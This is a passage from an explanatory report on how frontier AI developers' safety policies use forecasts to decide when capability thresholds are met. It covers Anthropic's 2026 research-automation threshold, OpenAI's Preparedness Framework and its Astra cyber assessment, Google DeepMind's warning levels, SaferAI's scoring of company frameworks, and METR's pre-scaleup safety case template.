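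Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead in highly capable AI and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

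### A threshold that Anthropic met in advance

In the current version, from July 2026, one threshold, for AI that automates AI research, includes a forecast in its definition. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include such automation. The second condition requires the company to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate.

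Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' normal progress in one. If training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each normally tripled in a year, effective compute would grow 9-fold, or 81-fold at double the rate. Anthropic compares the rate with both what it would expect without a significant contribution from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without one, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

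On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said that it had met this threshold. In an amended filing for its stock-market listing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In an earlier version of the filing, it had said only that it might soon meet the threshold. A day before the announcement, Anthropic had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the report is about a single model and the announcement is about where the research is heading.

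Here Anthropic acted on a forecast before its tests gave a definite answer. The forecast didn't have to be very accurate. If progress slows, Anthropic will have prepared too early, but for a threshold about rapid acceleration, waiting for proof would be worse because it would leave less time to respond. METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July, so the forecast may have been late.

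Anthropic's obligations under the decision are less clear. The policy calls for outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold, and leaves out important information. If Anthropic has met the threshold because of models it expects to build, but its newest model hasn't crossed it, the rule doesn't obviously apply yet.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

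OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), gave forecasting a prominent place, describing processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". According to OpenAI (2026), the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), remains the foundation of the company's approach. In May, the company published a separate document to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and California's law.

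The framework has two main thresholds. According to passages quoted by METR, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Checking for Critical capability only after a model is finished is therefore too late to meet the second requirement.

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based this conclusion on expert assessments and internal tests of the model over the previous few days, rather than on extrapolation.

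The wording is close to the April version of SB 1047, which would have excused a developer who could rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI instead took being unable to rule one out as a reason to respond, which requires much less evidence. In AISI's December tests, GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened network in every completed run, which suggests that the caution was justified.

Google DeepMind relies on warning levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The latest version, from April 2026, adds lower Tracked Capability Levels. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching one of these triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards before the model reaches a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies safety and security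 measures before models reach the critical levels.

The company has to test often enough to notice the warning, but it doesn't have to predict its next model's exact score. Like other policies that rely on weaker abilities appearing first, this one fails if a single training run takes a model past both levels.

### How firm the company policies are

Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice. Several of the frameworks have changed since.

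Two of the weaknesses bear directly on forecasts. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can say whether a forecast is accurate enough, because a 1% chance of exceeding a threshold might be acceptable to the company or far too high. Companies also tend to use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause, so an outsider who knew a company's forecast might still be unable to predict what the company would do.

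Stelling and colleagues say thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. They don't propose a size for the margin, and Anthropic's experience suggests why choosing one is difficult.

### METR's template for smaller developers

Of the company policies and templates discussed here, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* comes closest to letting a developer proceed based on a forecast. Under it, the developer tests its current models and fits scaling laws to estimate how much training compute it would take to exceed each threshold. It shares these estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months. Staff also warn the chief executive if a model may be about to cross a threshold. Stricter rules apply once a model crosses one.

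Those rules include a "pre-scaleup safety case". Before training its leading model further, the developer must use test results, scaling laws and records of the model's behaviour to argue that the next increase in scale won't take the model past a hazardous threshold for which safeguards are not in place. A third party must approve the argument, and the developer may then scale only as far as the argument covers.

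SB 1047 would have let a developer approve its own forecast, even for a model much larger than any it had trained. METR's version starts from a model the developer has already tested, and requires another full round of tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months. In the invented example, the 99% limit is a score of about 20% at four times the compute of the largest tested model, and 50% at a hundred times.

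METR warns that the stricter rules may not be adequate for companies building the most advanced models. The template also doesn't specify how confident the developer has to be that the next model will stay below the threshold, so the third party would have to decide.
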